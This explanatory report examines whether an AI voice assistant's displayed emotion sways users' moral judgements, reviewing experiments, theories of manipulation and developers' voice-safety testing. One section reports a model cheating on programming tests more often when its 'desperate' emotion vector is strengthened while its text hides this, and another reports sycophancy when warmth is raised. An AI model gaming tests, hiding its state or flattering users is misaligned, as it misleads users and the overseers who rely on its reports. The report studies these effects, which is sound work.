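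People also misread some versions of the bot. In a separate check with 193 people, 89 per cent correctly identified the bot's attitude, but only 59 per cent identified its level of authority. When the bot was meant to be both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter recognised it as submissive. The lack of an effect is therefore weaker evidence about authority than about optimism.

The money was also virtual, so giving it away cost the participants nothing. They were choosing between two good causes, and a bot that could not change that choice might still persuade someone who was undecided about giving at all.

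### When emotion backfires

An emotional display can fail by making an adviser less influential than a neutral one, or by pushing people away from the adviser's position. The smiling face in the moon task and the friendly voice in question answering failed in the first way. One listener said the friendly voice seemed too casual, as though the speaker did not take the topic seriously.

Alam, Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *Would you trust a robot with your mental health?*, looked for the second kind. In an online study, they showed 115 people a video of the robot Pepper arguing that robots could be psychologists. In the emotional version, Pepper told the story of a woman who became severely depressed after losing her child. In the logical version, it listed four reasons. Participants rated the idea of a robot psychologist before and after the video, on a combined scale from −12 to 12.

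The researchers also asked participants for their opinion beforehand and sorted the answers by whether they were based on feelings or reasons. Among people with reasoned opinions whose ratings fell, the average drop was 7.11 points after the emotional appeal and 3.25 after the logical one. This comparison involved only 17 people and left out everyone whose rating stayed the same or rose. An appeal could therefore look harmful on this measure if it upset a few people badly while winning over many others.

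The published averages allow a fairer comparison. They are consistent with a group of 34 people with reasoned opinions, 16 of whom saw the emotional appeal and 18 the logical one. If those numbers are right, ratings fell by about 3.7 points on average after the emotional appeal and did not change after the logical one. The difference is still statistically significant, but with so few people it could plausibly be anywhere from half a point to nearly seven points.

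It is less clear that emotion was responsible. The two videos had different scripts, and Pepper spoke with an Indian accent in the emotional one and a British accent in the logical one. The researchers chose the accents after tests in which the Indian accent seemed to help the story arouse emotion. Participants may have been reacting to the accent, or to a robot claiming to care about a grieving mother. Alam and colleagues found evidence that an emotional script and delivery together can backfire with some audiences, but they did not test an emotional delivery of the same words.

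Exaggeration is another likely cause of failure. In the shopping task run by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the emotional voice raised people's intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76 on a seven-point scale, but most of the gain disappeared when the researchers exaggerated the emotion. An urgent voice showed a similar pattern, and one participant said it was motivating at first but then they started to resist it. Exaggerating an assistant's emotion could therefore make it less persuasive, whether a developer does it to gain influence or an experimenter does it to get a clear result.

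### What carries over to moral acceptance

The finding most likely to transfer is that an emotional display has to suit the situation. Smiling did not help an adviser in a moon-crash scenario, coquetry did badly in calls to customers, and friendliness lowered trust in factual statements. A grave moral question is more like the moon crash than shopping, so a cheerful "That depends" about reading a partner's messages might make the assistant seem flippant and its answer easier to dismiss. This is a reason to doubt that warmth always makes people more permissive.

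The effect sizes are less likely to transfer, because people may give less weight to an expert-sounding voice when a question has no agreed answer. Liu and colleagues report that people follow robots more when a task is difficult, yet Arlinghaus and colleagues found that people relied on Pepper far less when choosing a patient for an intensive-care bed than when choosing a scanner. People seem to welcome a machine's advice when a decision is difficult because they lack information, but they may not when it is difficult because of what is at stake for others.

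Existing opinions also matter. In the moon game, players who had ranked the milk first were much more reluctant to move it than players who had started with the parachute, and this difference was clearer than any effect of the character's smile. Many moral convictions are firmer than opinions about how to rank these items. Displayed emotion should have more influence on questions where people are unsure, such as whether it is acceptable to sell a present.

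The outcomes also differ in kind. A customer may agree to buy something to end a telephone call, and a player may let a robot choose because it is less effort, without either of them believing anything new. An assistant's tone may also persuade somebody that snooping would be acceptable, even if they never do it. An experiment that recorded only behaviour would miss that change in belief.

| Study | What varied | Outcome | Size | Relevance to moral acceptance |
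|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torre and colleagues, face and voice | Smile in either, both or neither | Following survival advice | No overall effect (597 people) | Moderate: same words, but no moral question |
| Torre and colleagues, face only | Smiling or neutral face | Following survival advice | Neutral face more influential (101 people) | Moderate: suggests that an unsuitable display can fail |
| Ghazali and colleagues | Trustworthy or untrustworthy features | Requests for help | 5.31 against 4.25 out of 10 | Low: fixed features |
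| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Authoritative voice | Choosing a false statement | 22.7% to 77.3% | Low: authority, not emotion |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Emotional voice | Choosing a false statement; trust | 27.2% to 81.8%; 4.97 to 5.20 | Moderate: emotion, but 36 people and adjusted wording |
| Jia and colleagues | Gentle, stern or coquettish tone | Persuading customers | Gentle and stern did better | Moderate: real calls, commercial outcome |
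| *The Sound of Persuasion* | Male or female voice | Political opinions | No overall effect (4,300 people) | Low: voice trait, though the topics are closer |
| *The Bots of Persuasion* | Personality expressed in wording | Splitting a virtual €10 | No overall effect (360 people) | Low: text only |
| Alam and colleagues | Emotional or logical appeal, with different accents | Attitude to robot psychologists | Larger falls after emotion in one subgroup of 17 | Low: script and accent also changed |

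## When influence through displayed emotion is manipulation

Displayed emotion is most clearly objectionable when it amounts to **manipulation**, which is roughly influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning. The main philosophical accounts of manipulation don't always agree about the same voice, as four cases bring out:

- A user who hasn't slept asks whether it is all right to drive a friend home through the night. The assistant says that this would put both of them at risk, and it sounds worried.
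- A user asks about reading a partner's messages. The assistant says "That depends" so brightly that the user stops hesitating and reads them.
- A user asks about selling a birthday present. The assistant says that it is permissible, in a tone that the software picked at random for variety and that happens to sound disapproving.
- A user asks about a medicine they give their father. The assistant reports in a flat voice that the maker has recalled it because it can damage the heart, and the user decides that telling him can wait until the weekend.

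### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them. They think the harm to people's autonomy is deeper than any financial loss. Their examples in *Online Manipulation* (2019) include advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers.

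Users hear the tone of voice, but they may not realise that it is changing their judgement or that somebody chose it for that purpose. On this account, using the bright voice is manipulation if users don't notice its effect and a developer picked it because it relaxes people who feel guilty. The worried voice doesn't exploit a weakness, because it conveys the same warning as the words. Neither the random tone nor the flat voice is aimed at anyone.

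Some manipulation, however, is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes in its list of manipulative tactics making it clear to someone that you will sulk or withdraw your friendship if they choose the wrong option. A companion app would be using this tactic if its character turned cold whenever the user planned an evening out.

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason. On this view, the same recording could inform one listener and manipulate another, depending on how it affects them. If the tired driver infers from the worried voice that the danger is serious, they are using the voice as evidence, but if they merely catch the worry and stay put because they feel uneasy, it has bypassed their reasoning.

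On this account, some influence that looks manipulative also does not count as manipulation. A politician might use biblical references in a speech so that religious voters will think he is one of them. The voters reason from the references to his character and from his character to their vote, and he relies on this reasoning. A user who takes a cheerful voice as evidence that snooping is acceptable reasons in much the same way.

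Robert Noggle treats manipulation as a kind of trickery in which the manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something that, by the manipulator's own standards, that person should not. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk calls this the most influential account and says it avoids the counterexamples to its rivals, but goes on to reject it.

Noggle's account handles fear well. The encyclopedia's list of tactics also includes drawing someone's attention to something they fear about an option and heightening that fear. The worried voice does roughly this to the driver, but it is still fair on Noggle's account because the danger is real and the driver ought to fear it. The same alarm would be manipulation if the developer knew the journey was safe.

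But Noggle's account relies on the manipulator's own standards, which has an odd result. Suppose a developer sincerely sees nothing wrong with reading a partner's messages and gives the assistant a cheerful voice to put users at ease about doing it. On Noggle's account, the developer is spreading a mistaken view but not manipulating anyone.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery |
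|---|---|---|---|
| Worried voice, real danger | No | Only if the user just catches the worry | No, because the worry fits |
| Bright voice, doubtful act | Yes, if somebody chose it to relax users who don't notice | Only if the user just catches the cheerfulness | Yes, if somebody chose it to remove unease they thought justified |
| Random tone | No | Only if the user just catches the disapproval | No, because nobody attempts anything |
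| Flat voice, grave news | Only if somebody chose it to stop users acting | Only if the calm itself lulls the user | Only if somebody wanted users to worry too little |

Two of the three accounts of manipulation depend on what somebody wanted. But the random tone and the flat voice can mislead a user about how serious a matter is even if nobody wanted that. An objection that covers these cases has to be about misleading people, whether or not anyone is manipulating them.

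### Whether the display misleads

The objection can be set out as an argument:

1. Displayed emotion looks like a sign that the speaker has evaluated something, as worry looks like a sign that the speaker sees a danger.
2. No such evaluation lies behind an assistant's display.
3. Users respond to the display as if one did.

Therefore the display misleads them.

Much displayed emotion is only manners, which counts against the claim that it looks like an evaluation. Visitors don't usually take a receptionist's smile as a judgment of their reason for coming. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh notes in *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012) that a friendly appearance is enough in many settings.

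The more an assistant's tone changes with the subject, the more reason users have to read a judgement into it. A user who hears the same cheerful tone about recipes, the weather and a partner's messages has some reason to treat it as politeness. But if the assistant is cheerful about recipes and grave about tax fraud, its tone seems to depend on the subject, so a cheerful answer about the messages sounds like approval.

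The kind of conversation matters too. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), Danaher argues that a robot's signal deceives when it violates the expectations that normally go with such signals and serves some ulterior end. Danaher borrows an example from Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, in which someone who has written a poem asks a friend about it, and the friend says it must have taken a lot of work. That evasion is acceptable as politeness. Somebody who asks whether an act would wrong their partner expects more candour, so a tone that would be acceptable as politeness elsewhere may not be acceptable here.

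The claim that no evaluation lies behind the display could mean that a feeling is missing or that an assessment is. Critics have mostly had feeling in mind. As Danaher reports, Sherry Turkle objects to robots that cry, laugh or express concern, on the ground that "simulated feeling is never feeling". Coeckelbergh finds three separate charges in the complaint that emotional robots deceive, and none of them strong:

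- They intend to deceive. But current robots have no intentions, and their designers usually just want people to accept them.
- Their emotions are unreal. If this means artificially produced, it doesn't seem to matter to people who respond emotionally to characters in films and games. If it means that the emotions express no inner self, it relies on a fairly recent Western idea of what emotions are.
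- They pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. This assumes a sharp line between what a robot is and how it appears, which some philosophers reject.

Coeckelbergh would ask whether an emotion is appropriate to its setting instead of whether it is authentic. For now, though, designers who want people to trust their robots should avoid emotional displays that people might call inauthentic.

Danaher defends ethical behaviourism, the view that, for ethical purposes, outward behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's inner states, since even loving partners can't inspect each other's feelings directly. On this view, a robot that seems affectionate is deceptive if its other behaviour contradicts the affection, but not just because it is a robot.

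This consistency test works for assessments as well as feelings. If the assistant that sounds worried about the night drive also suggests waiting until morning, and gives the same warning when asked again, its worry fits the rest of its behaviour. The random tone fails the test as soon as the user repeats the question and hears approval. The bright voice fails if the assistant, when pressed, gives strong reasons against reading the messages. But most people probably ask only once, so they won't see the inconsistency. Danaher accepts that people can jump to conclusions about a robot, and that a malicious actor could take advantage of this.

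Danaher is more critical of signals that hide a robot's abilities, as when it turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording. *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), by Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger, classifies cases of this "dishonest anthropomorphism" and the harms they can cause. According to Danaher, Leong and Selinger worry that humanlike features trigger automatic expectations, which companies or others could exploit.

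A tone of voice can conceal an interest in a similar way. Suppose the assistant that answers the question about the birthday present is run by a resale company, which earns a commission on each sale and gives the assistant a delighted voice. Without being told about the commission, the user hears something like a friend's opinion. Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and calls this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after the character who wrote another man's love letters.

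Danaher regards such concealment as betrayal if users have come to treat a robot as a friend, because friendship carries duties of loyalty that a market exchange does not. The delighted voice would then be worse from a companion app than from a shop's telephone line. The argument assumes that a robot's friendliness can be genuine, since otherwise there would be no friendship to betray. People who doubt this could appeal instead to the special duty of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client, which Danaher also mentions. That duty seems to suit moral advice, where people rely on the adviser to put their interests first.

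The evidence is incomplete on whether users respond to the display as a sign of an evaluation. People read intentions into an animated opponent's smile, though possibly less so when they believe a computer is playing. Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel, whose work Danaher discusses, argue that people can react to emotional cues immediately, without forming any belief about what the other feels. They see emotion as a way for two parties to coordinate. Dumouchel and a co-author therefore reject the charge that emotional robots are "cheating".

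The problem with that defence is that a bright voice that makes users comfortable with snooping without affecting their beliefs still bypasses their reasoning, even though it doesn't deceive them.

Telling users the truth may not be enough either. *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (Schwitzgebel and Sebo, 2025) imagines a machine with an expressive face and voice and a label stating that it is not sentient. A user could believe the label and still feel that the machine is sentient. Similarly, a user might know that a style setting produced an assistant's cheerful tone and still find it reassuring.

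How far a display misleads depends on how well it tracks the assistant's assessment. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant finds serious objections to 30 per cent of the acts users ask about. It sounds concerned about 80 per cent of those acts and 20 per cent of the others. The probability that a concerned voice goes with a serious objection is

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63.

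If the assistant sounds concerned at random, the probability that there is a serious objection stays at 0.30. A user who treats that concern as informative will be about twice as confident as they should be that there is one.

### Reactions that fit the facts

Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose that artificial entities should prompt emotional reactions that suit the entities' capacities and moral status, meaning how much they matter for their own sake. Designers can prompt too strong a reaction by giving a mere tool a cute face that inspires deep empathy, or too weak a one by putting a being that can suffer in a bland box. They can also prompt the wrong kind of reaction, for instance by making a contented system scream.

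Overshooting is the more likely mistake with current assistants. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024) summarises earlier findings that people gave robots more moral consideration when told the robots could feel, and were less likely to sacrifice entities described as having emotions.

But the proposal concerns how people feel towards the AI, and an assistant could comply with it and still distort their view of something else. Even if a user correctly regards the assistant as an unfeeling tool, its cheerful voice might settle their doubts about the messages.

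The idea can also apply to the subject of the conversation, so that a display should prompt alarm about a recalled medicine and hesitation about private messages. This standard resembles Noggle's but doesn't refer to anyone's intentions or opinions, so the flat voice also fails it, as does the random tone whenever it gives the wrong impression.

Someone has to decide which reaction fits, which is easy for the sleepless driver but hard for an act about which people disagree. Schwitzgebel and Sebo face a similar problem because experts disagree about the moral status of AI. They suggest that designs should reflect this disagreement by making users suitably uncertain, rather than confident that the system has some middling status. By analogy, an assistant could sound undecided about a question on which thoughtful people disagree. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)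 objects that the original policy assumes that someone can assess an AI system's moral standing with reasonable confidence. The advice about uncertainty partly answers this objection. It helps less with everyday moral questions, because there is no agreed group of experts whose doubts an assistant could reflect.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo make an exception for fiction and role-play, where people can grieve for a character as long as their ordinary attitudes return afterwards. Coeckelbergh (2018) similarly compares machine "deception" to stage magic. People at a magic show know there is a trick, and they go home with the same views about right and wrong. Moral advice is rarely like fiction or magic, because someone who asks whether to sell a birthday present may act on the answer.

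### In defence of emotional displays

People use emotion to direct one another's attention. A worried voice may get the tired driver to think about the passenger when the same sentence spoken flatly would not. A lack of emotion can also mislead, as in the flat report of the recall. Some displayed emotion is therefore part of giving good advice.

Developers can't avoid the problem by removing emotion, because listeners hear some emotion in any voice. In the chat-balloon experiment, people thought even the motionless balloon conveyed a little sadness. *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Deceptive) Actors* similarly argues that a robot without "deceptive" social cues is conceivable but not practical. Developers therefore have to choose some display, but some choices are better than others.

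A tone that matches the assistant's assessment can also be informative. When the assistant says "That depends," a concerned voice can convey how serious its doubts are faster than another sentence could. The advantage of the extra sentence is that the user can question it and it will appear in the transcript.

Many users would choose warmth. Coeckelbergh warns that critics risk paternalism when they tell people who enjoy a robot's company that their experience is an illusion. Schwitzgebel and Sebo allow that the risks may be acceptable if they fall only on people who take part knowingly and willingly. But a person who picks a friendly voice has not agreed to let it soften advice about their partner's privacy, just as a patient who likes a cheerful doctor has not agreed to a cheerful account of their test results. To really consent, users would need to know how the warmth affects their judgement,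 which nobody can yet tell them with much confidence. Even that knowledge might not protect them, since noticing the attempt to persuade did not protect Van Zant and Berger's listeners.

### Whether an assistant's concern can be sincere

Research on the inner workings of language models bears on whether an assistant's emotion ever comes from an evaluation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. After some filtering, this gave an "emotion vector", a pattern of activity associated with that emotion.

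In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the stated dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, activity along the "terrified" vector increased, most sharply just before the assistant's reply. The rest of the user's cheerful message stayed the same, so the model was responding to the danger rather than the user's mood. In a separate test with eight prompts, the reply's emotional content correlated more strongly with activity just before the reply (0.87) than with activity at the end of the user's message (0.59).

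The vectors also affect what the model writes. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the model normally disagreed politely. It called the ability a profound gift when the researchers strengthened the "loving" vector, and disagreed more bluntly when they weakened it. Warmth and content were linked in this model, so a developer who makes an assistant warmer may also make it agree with users more.

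An assistant's concern could be called sincere in a minimal sense if the same assessment shapes both its answer and the emotion it displays. The Tylenol result suggests that an alarmed written reply can meet this standard, which is evidence against the blanket claim that nothing lies behind an assistant's emotion. The result does not show that the model feels alarm, and Sofroniew and colleagues state that their work doesn't address subjective experience.

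The emotion also probably does not belong to the assistant in particular. The same vectors activate for the emotions of users and fictional characters. They mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the researchers found no clear sign of a lasting mood.

The emotion a model displays can also differ from its internal state. When the researchers strengthened the "desperate" vector, the model cheated more often on programming tests it could not pass honestly. The rate rose from about 5 per cent at the lowest setting to about 70 per cent at the highest, yet the text of one transcript showed no desperation. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express emotions may teach it to conceal them instead.

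All of these tests used text. If a separate component reads the finished reply aloud, it may not have access to the internal activity that shaped the words, so its worried tone could be unrelated to any assessment of danger. For a speech-to-speech model, researchers would need to check whether the same internal activity influences both the answer and the voice.

### Influence that nobody intended

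Susser and colleagues' definition requires someone to target a weakness, and Noggle's requires an attempt. Danaher's definition of robotic deception requires the robot or a third party to have an ulterior end. None of these definitions clearly covers Alfie's fearful face, which resulted from similarities between words, or a warm manner that a model has learned from listeners' preferences.

Some philosophers define manipulation as careless influence. Under this definition, manipulators want to affect people but don't care whether their method helps people see the relevant reasons. They need not want to mislead anyone. A company would meet this definition if it trained an assistant to sound pleasant in order to keep subscribers, and never considered how the pleasantness affected serious advice. An assistant whose tone varied at random probably would not count if its designers wanted variety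 and weren't trying to influence anyone. Legal definitions may differ.

People can be responsible for harm without manipulating anyone. A pharmacist who mixes up two labels is to blame if ordinary care would have prevented the mistake. Responsibility for the effects of displayed emotion depends largely on who could have foreseen and changed them. An app developer who asks for a cheerful voice bears little responsibility in a recipe app but more in a counselling app. The company that trains the speech model can usually find out more about how its voices affect listeners, because it has more users and more means of testing. When one company supplies the words and another the voice, each may assume that the other has checked the result.

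Users remain responsible for what they do after hearing the advice, but they can't easily tell how a voice has affected their judgement, while a company can test this by experiment. If the company learns that its cheerful voice makes people more comfortable reading a partner's messages, and keeps the voice because customers like it, it can no longer call the effect accidental.

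## What developers' safety tests record about tone and voice

Developers describe a model's safety tests and safeguards in documents called **system cards**. For voice assistants, these mostly cover the words of an answer rather than its delivery or its effect on the listener. Suppose a user asks about reading a partner's messages and the assistant brightly replies, "That depends." A check of the words would find nothing wrong. A check of the delivery would test whether the voice sounds approving, and a check of the effect would test whether people who hear it become more accepting of the snooping.

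### GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI tested the safety of GPT-4o, a speech-to-speech model, by turning existing written prompts into audio and playing them to the model. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company scored only the text of the replies, except where it had to judge the audio itself. The model avoided unsafe content in 95 per cent of written replies and 93 per cent of spoken ones, so its safety training had mostly carried over to speech. The model's tone of voice did not affect these scores.

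The safeguards in the released product also relied on transcripts. A moderation program checked the text of what the user and the assistant had said and blocked some kinds of harmful content. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech partly because it might be more evocative than the same content in writing, but the safeguard looked for such language in a transcript of the user's request. Checking transcripts can work to block a whole category of speech, but it can't detect problems in the tone of moral advice when the words may be fine.

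OpenAI did monitor the sound for one purpose. In rare cases the model had imitated the user's voice, so the company built a program that checked, as the model spoke, whether it was still using its approved voice. In internal tests the program caught every meaningful deviation, and 96 per cent of its alarms in English were correct. Monitoring audio in real time was therefore practical in 2024. A monitor for displayed emotion would probably make more mistakes, because listeners often disagree about which emotion they hear.

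More than 100 outside red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, also tested GPT-4o. Some got it to repeat false information aloud and to produce conspiracy theories. They worried that these would be more persuasive in speech, especially if someone told the model to speak emotively or emphatically. OpenAI responded in the model's system card by pointing to its study of persuasion.

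### The voice persuasion study

OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe for one party. Participants heard a recorded message from GPT-4o or a human, or had a spoken conversation with one of them. The AI recordings shifted hypothetical party preferences 78 per cent as much as the human recordings did, and the AI conversations shifted them 65 per cent as much as the human conversations did. A week later, the effect was 0.8 per cent for AI conversations and −0.72 per cent for AI recordings, which suggests that little of it lasted.

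The two main percentages have different baselines. Suppose a human recording moved opinion by 2 points and a human conversation moved it by 4. The AI recording would then have moved it by about 1.6 points and the AI conversation by 2.6. The AI conversation would have been more persuasive than the AI recording, despite its lower percentage.

Neither figure measures the effect of tone alone, because GPT-4o and the human speakers differed in what they said as well as how they said it. If the AI recording moved opinion by 1.6 points, the voice might have contributed almost all of that or none of it.

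OpenAI rated the voice as low risk using thresholds it had set in advance, and reported that the voice was no more persuasive than a person. But people persuade partly through tone, so a model that used emotion as skilfully as a human speaker would match the human baseline and still have a considerable effect on listeners.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as slightly riskier than its voice persuasion, just reaching "medium". The model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive than professional writing overall, but they were more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI changed its method for the voice study, so the lower rating for voice doesn't show that people resist speech more easily than text.

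### How persuasion left OpenAI's tracked risks

OpenAI tested persuasion because its Preparedness Framework required it. The company introduced the framework in late 2023 to guide decisions about releasing models. The first version listed persuasion as one of four "tracked" categories of risk, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Persuasion was the only one of the four that OpenAI tested in GPT-4o's audio as well as its text.

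The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is not one of them, and it is also missing from a new list of "research categories", which are possible severe risks that don't yet meet the criteria for tracking.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria that a capability now has to meet. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be immediate or irreversible. Persuasion doesn't fit the last criterion well, because opinions usually change gradually and can change back. This may explain why OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework.

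When it announced the change, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion in other ways, including its Model Spec (a public statement of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The restrictions and investigations suit organised political influence, such as a campaign that uses ChatGPT to write propaganda. They would not catch a default voice that makes users more relaxed about a friend's or partner's privacy, because nobody would be misusing the product. The Model Spec could set a standard for tone, but OpenAI would still need a test of whether a voice met it.

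Outside reactions were mixed. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the removal of the persuasion category and pointed out that similar frameworks at other companies lacked it too.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, keeps to the same narrower list of three categories in its sections on tracked capabilities. The company could still be studying persuasion outside the framework, but it no longer has to do so before releasing a model.

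### GPT-Live in 2026

OpenAI built new tests for GPT-Live around the ways people use speech. One set used recordings from users who had agreed to share them. The other used prompts that OpenAI wrote from its safety policies and converted into speech. Both sets were deliberately difficult, so the scores don't show how often problems occur in ordinary use.

Emotional reliance and mental health are the categories closest to displayed emotion. A score of 1 would mean that every reply was acceptable.

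| Test | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance, real prompts | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Emotional reliance, synthetic prompts | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Mental health, real prompts | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Mental health, synthetic prompts | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.81 |

On real prompts about emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 failed 18% of the time, compared with 12% for the older model. OpenAI describes this as a slight regression that was not statistically significant. A difference of that size would normally be significant with about 270 prompts or more, so the set was probably smaller. The test was also biased against the older model, because OpenAI built it around cases that model had handled badly. Some of those failures would have been due to chance, and any new model would tend to avoid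 them.

GPT-Live-1 did much better on the synthetic prompts than on the real conversations. OpenAI suggests that the two sets measure different things, since real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and the failures in them can be subtler. People usually become attached to a chatbot gradually, so the real conversations are probably the better guide to emotional reliance.

A good score on GPT-Live's emotional reliance measure would not rule out that its voice influences users. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* defines its own emotional reliance measure as a test for content that breaks OpenAI's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. Other language models grade the replies. If GPT-Live's measure works the same way, it tests whether a reply is acceptable, not how it affects the user. "I'm here whenever you want to talk" might pass as text, yet encourage more dependence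 in a tender voice than in a brisk one.

OpenAI doesn't say in the card that it scored GPT-Live's delivery. For the real recordings, it describes transcribing the audio, generating the model's response and evaluating that response, but doesn't specify whether the grader heard or read it. OpenAI stated in the 2024 card that it scored text, so the vaguer wording leaves open whether the method changed. Transcripts are the more likely basis, because a grader can judge most of the categories, such as hate and illicit behaviour, from the words. But OpenAI may also have judged the sound and not reported it.

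The red teaming came closer to testing how the model speaks. Testers inside and outside OpenAI tried the model before it had any safety training and again in two later rounds. Their categories included impersonation, "child-coded voice", emotional reliance, and scams and manipulation. OpenAI doesn't define the last category or publish separate results for it. Grouping manipulation with scams suggests that testers were looking for ways to use the model against other people, rather than for ways its voice might influence the person asking it for advice.

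OpenAI did have people listen to GPT-Live for another purpose. The preference tests behind its "pleasantness" results compared it with the older voice in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. These tests systematically took delivery into account, but the standard was how natural and enjoyable the conversation was.

GPT-Live can also now speak in ways that it couldn't when OpenAI tested it in July. When GPT-Live launched, ChatGPT offered nine preset voices. In September, OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers at other companies, who could use custom voices and style instructions to make it speak in ways that OpenAI had never tested.

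OpenAI opened a newer voice model, GPT-Live-1.1, to developers on 19 November, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*Liberty Times*). OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for this model, so the July card may no longer describe the company's current practice.

### A trial that measured users

OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) includes a randomised trial in which 981 people used text or voice versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers analysed the text and audio of 31,857 conversations and asked participants about loneliness, contact with other people, dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and reported less social contact. Participants largely chose how much to talk, so this doesn't show that heavy use was the cause.

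Fang and colleagues (2025), who describe the trial in full in a separate paper, randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. The trial is one of the few studies by a developer to vary how an assistant speaks and measure the effect on users. But the conversations were live, so the words varied along with the voice, and none of the main outcomes was a moral judgement. A similar trial could ask participants at the start and end how acceptable they found a set of everyday acts. OpenAI has promised longer-term monitoring for GPT-Live, but again with a focus on emotional reliance.

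### Other developers and the UK institute

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction to OpenAI. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. The new category covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The definition is not limited to text, so it could apply to a persuasive voice. But the threshold is harm on a severe scale, and an overly cheerful answer about a partner's messages would fall far below it unless the effect spread across very many users.

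In Anthropic's best-known work on the subject, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024), people rated their agreement with a claim, read an argument for it and rated their agreement again. The arguments came from people or from Anthropic's models, and all were presented as text. Anthropic left persuasion out of the commitments in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood.

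The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has helped to run much larger experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain exchanged written messages with 19 language models about political issues. Extra training aimed at persuasion made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, a larger gain than tailoring messages to individuals produced. The models also tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive. Training might also change how persuasive an assistant's voice is, but an experiment in text can't test that.

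None of these studies used a voice or a face. They would therefore miss an effect like that of the angry chat balloon.

### How accurate "unaudited" is

"Unaudited" is too strong if it means that nobody checks how assistants sound or affect people. OpenAI has monitored whose voice its model uses, had people compare voices for pleasantness, measured spoken persuasion on politics and followed users for a month. But no published test appears to keep the stated answer fixed, vary the displayed emotion and measure moral acceptance. The claim that current checks miss this influence is well supported for published tests, but only plausible for everything companies do in private.

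A private audit would still be of limited use to anyone outside the company. An app developer choosing a voice for a counselling service, for example, needs to see the results. Outside assessors may eventually help. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Those subjects could include how a model speaks to users, but OpenAI's description doesn't mention it.

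## How to measure the effect of displayed emotion

An audit of displayed emotion needs to measure both how often a deployed assistant shows each emotion and how much each emotion changes people's moral acceptance. There is nothing to fix if the assistant sounds warm in most of its answers but the warmth affects nobody, or if an emotion has a strong effect but the assistant never shows it.

When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation in text, it similarly counted how often the model used manipulative tactics and separately measured whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, the number of tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed. Counting warm replies would probably be an equally poor way to measure how much warmth influences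 people.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) took both steps for a different problem, AI models that side with their users too readily. They gave 11 models 2,000 disputes from an online forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not in the wrong in 51 per cent of the disputes. In experiments with 1,604 people, such replies made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. An audit of displayed emotion could follow the same plan, using recordings instead of text.

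### Recording what an assistant displays

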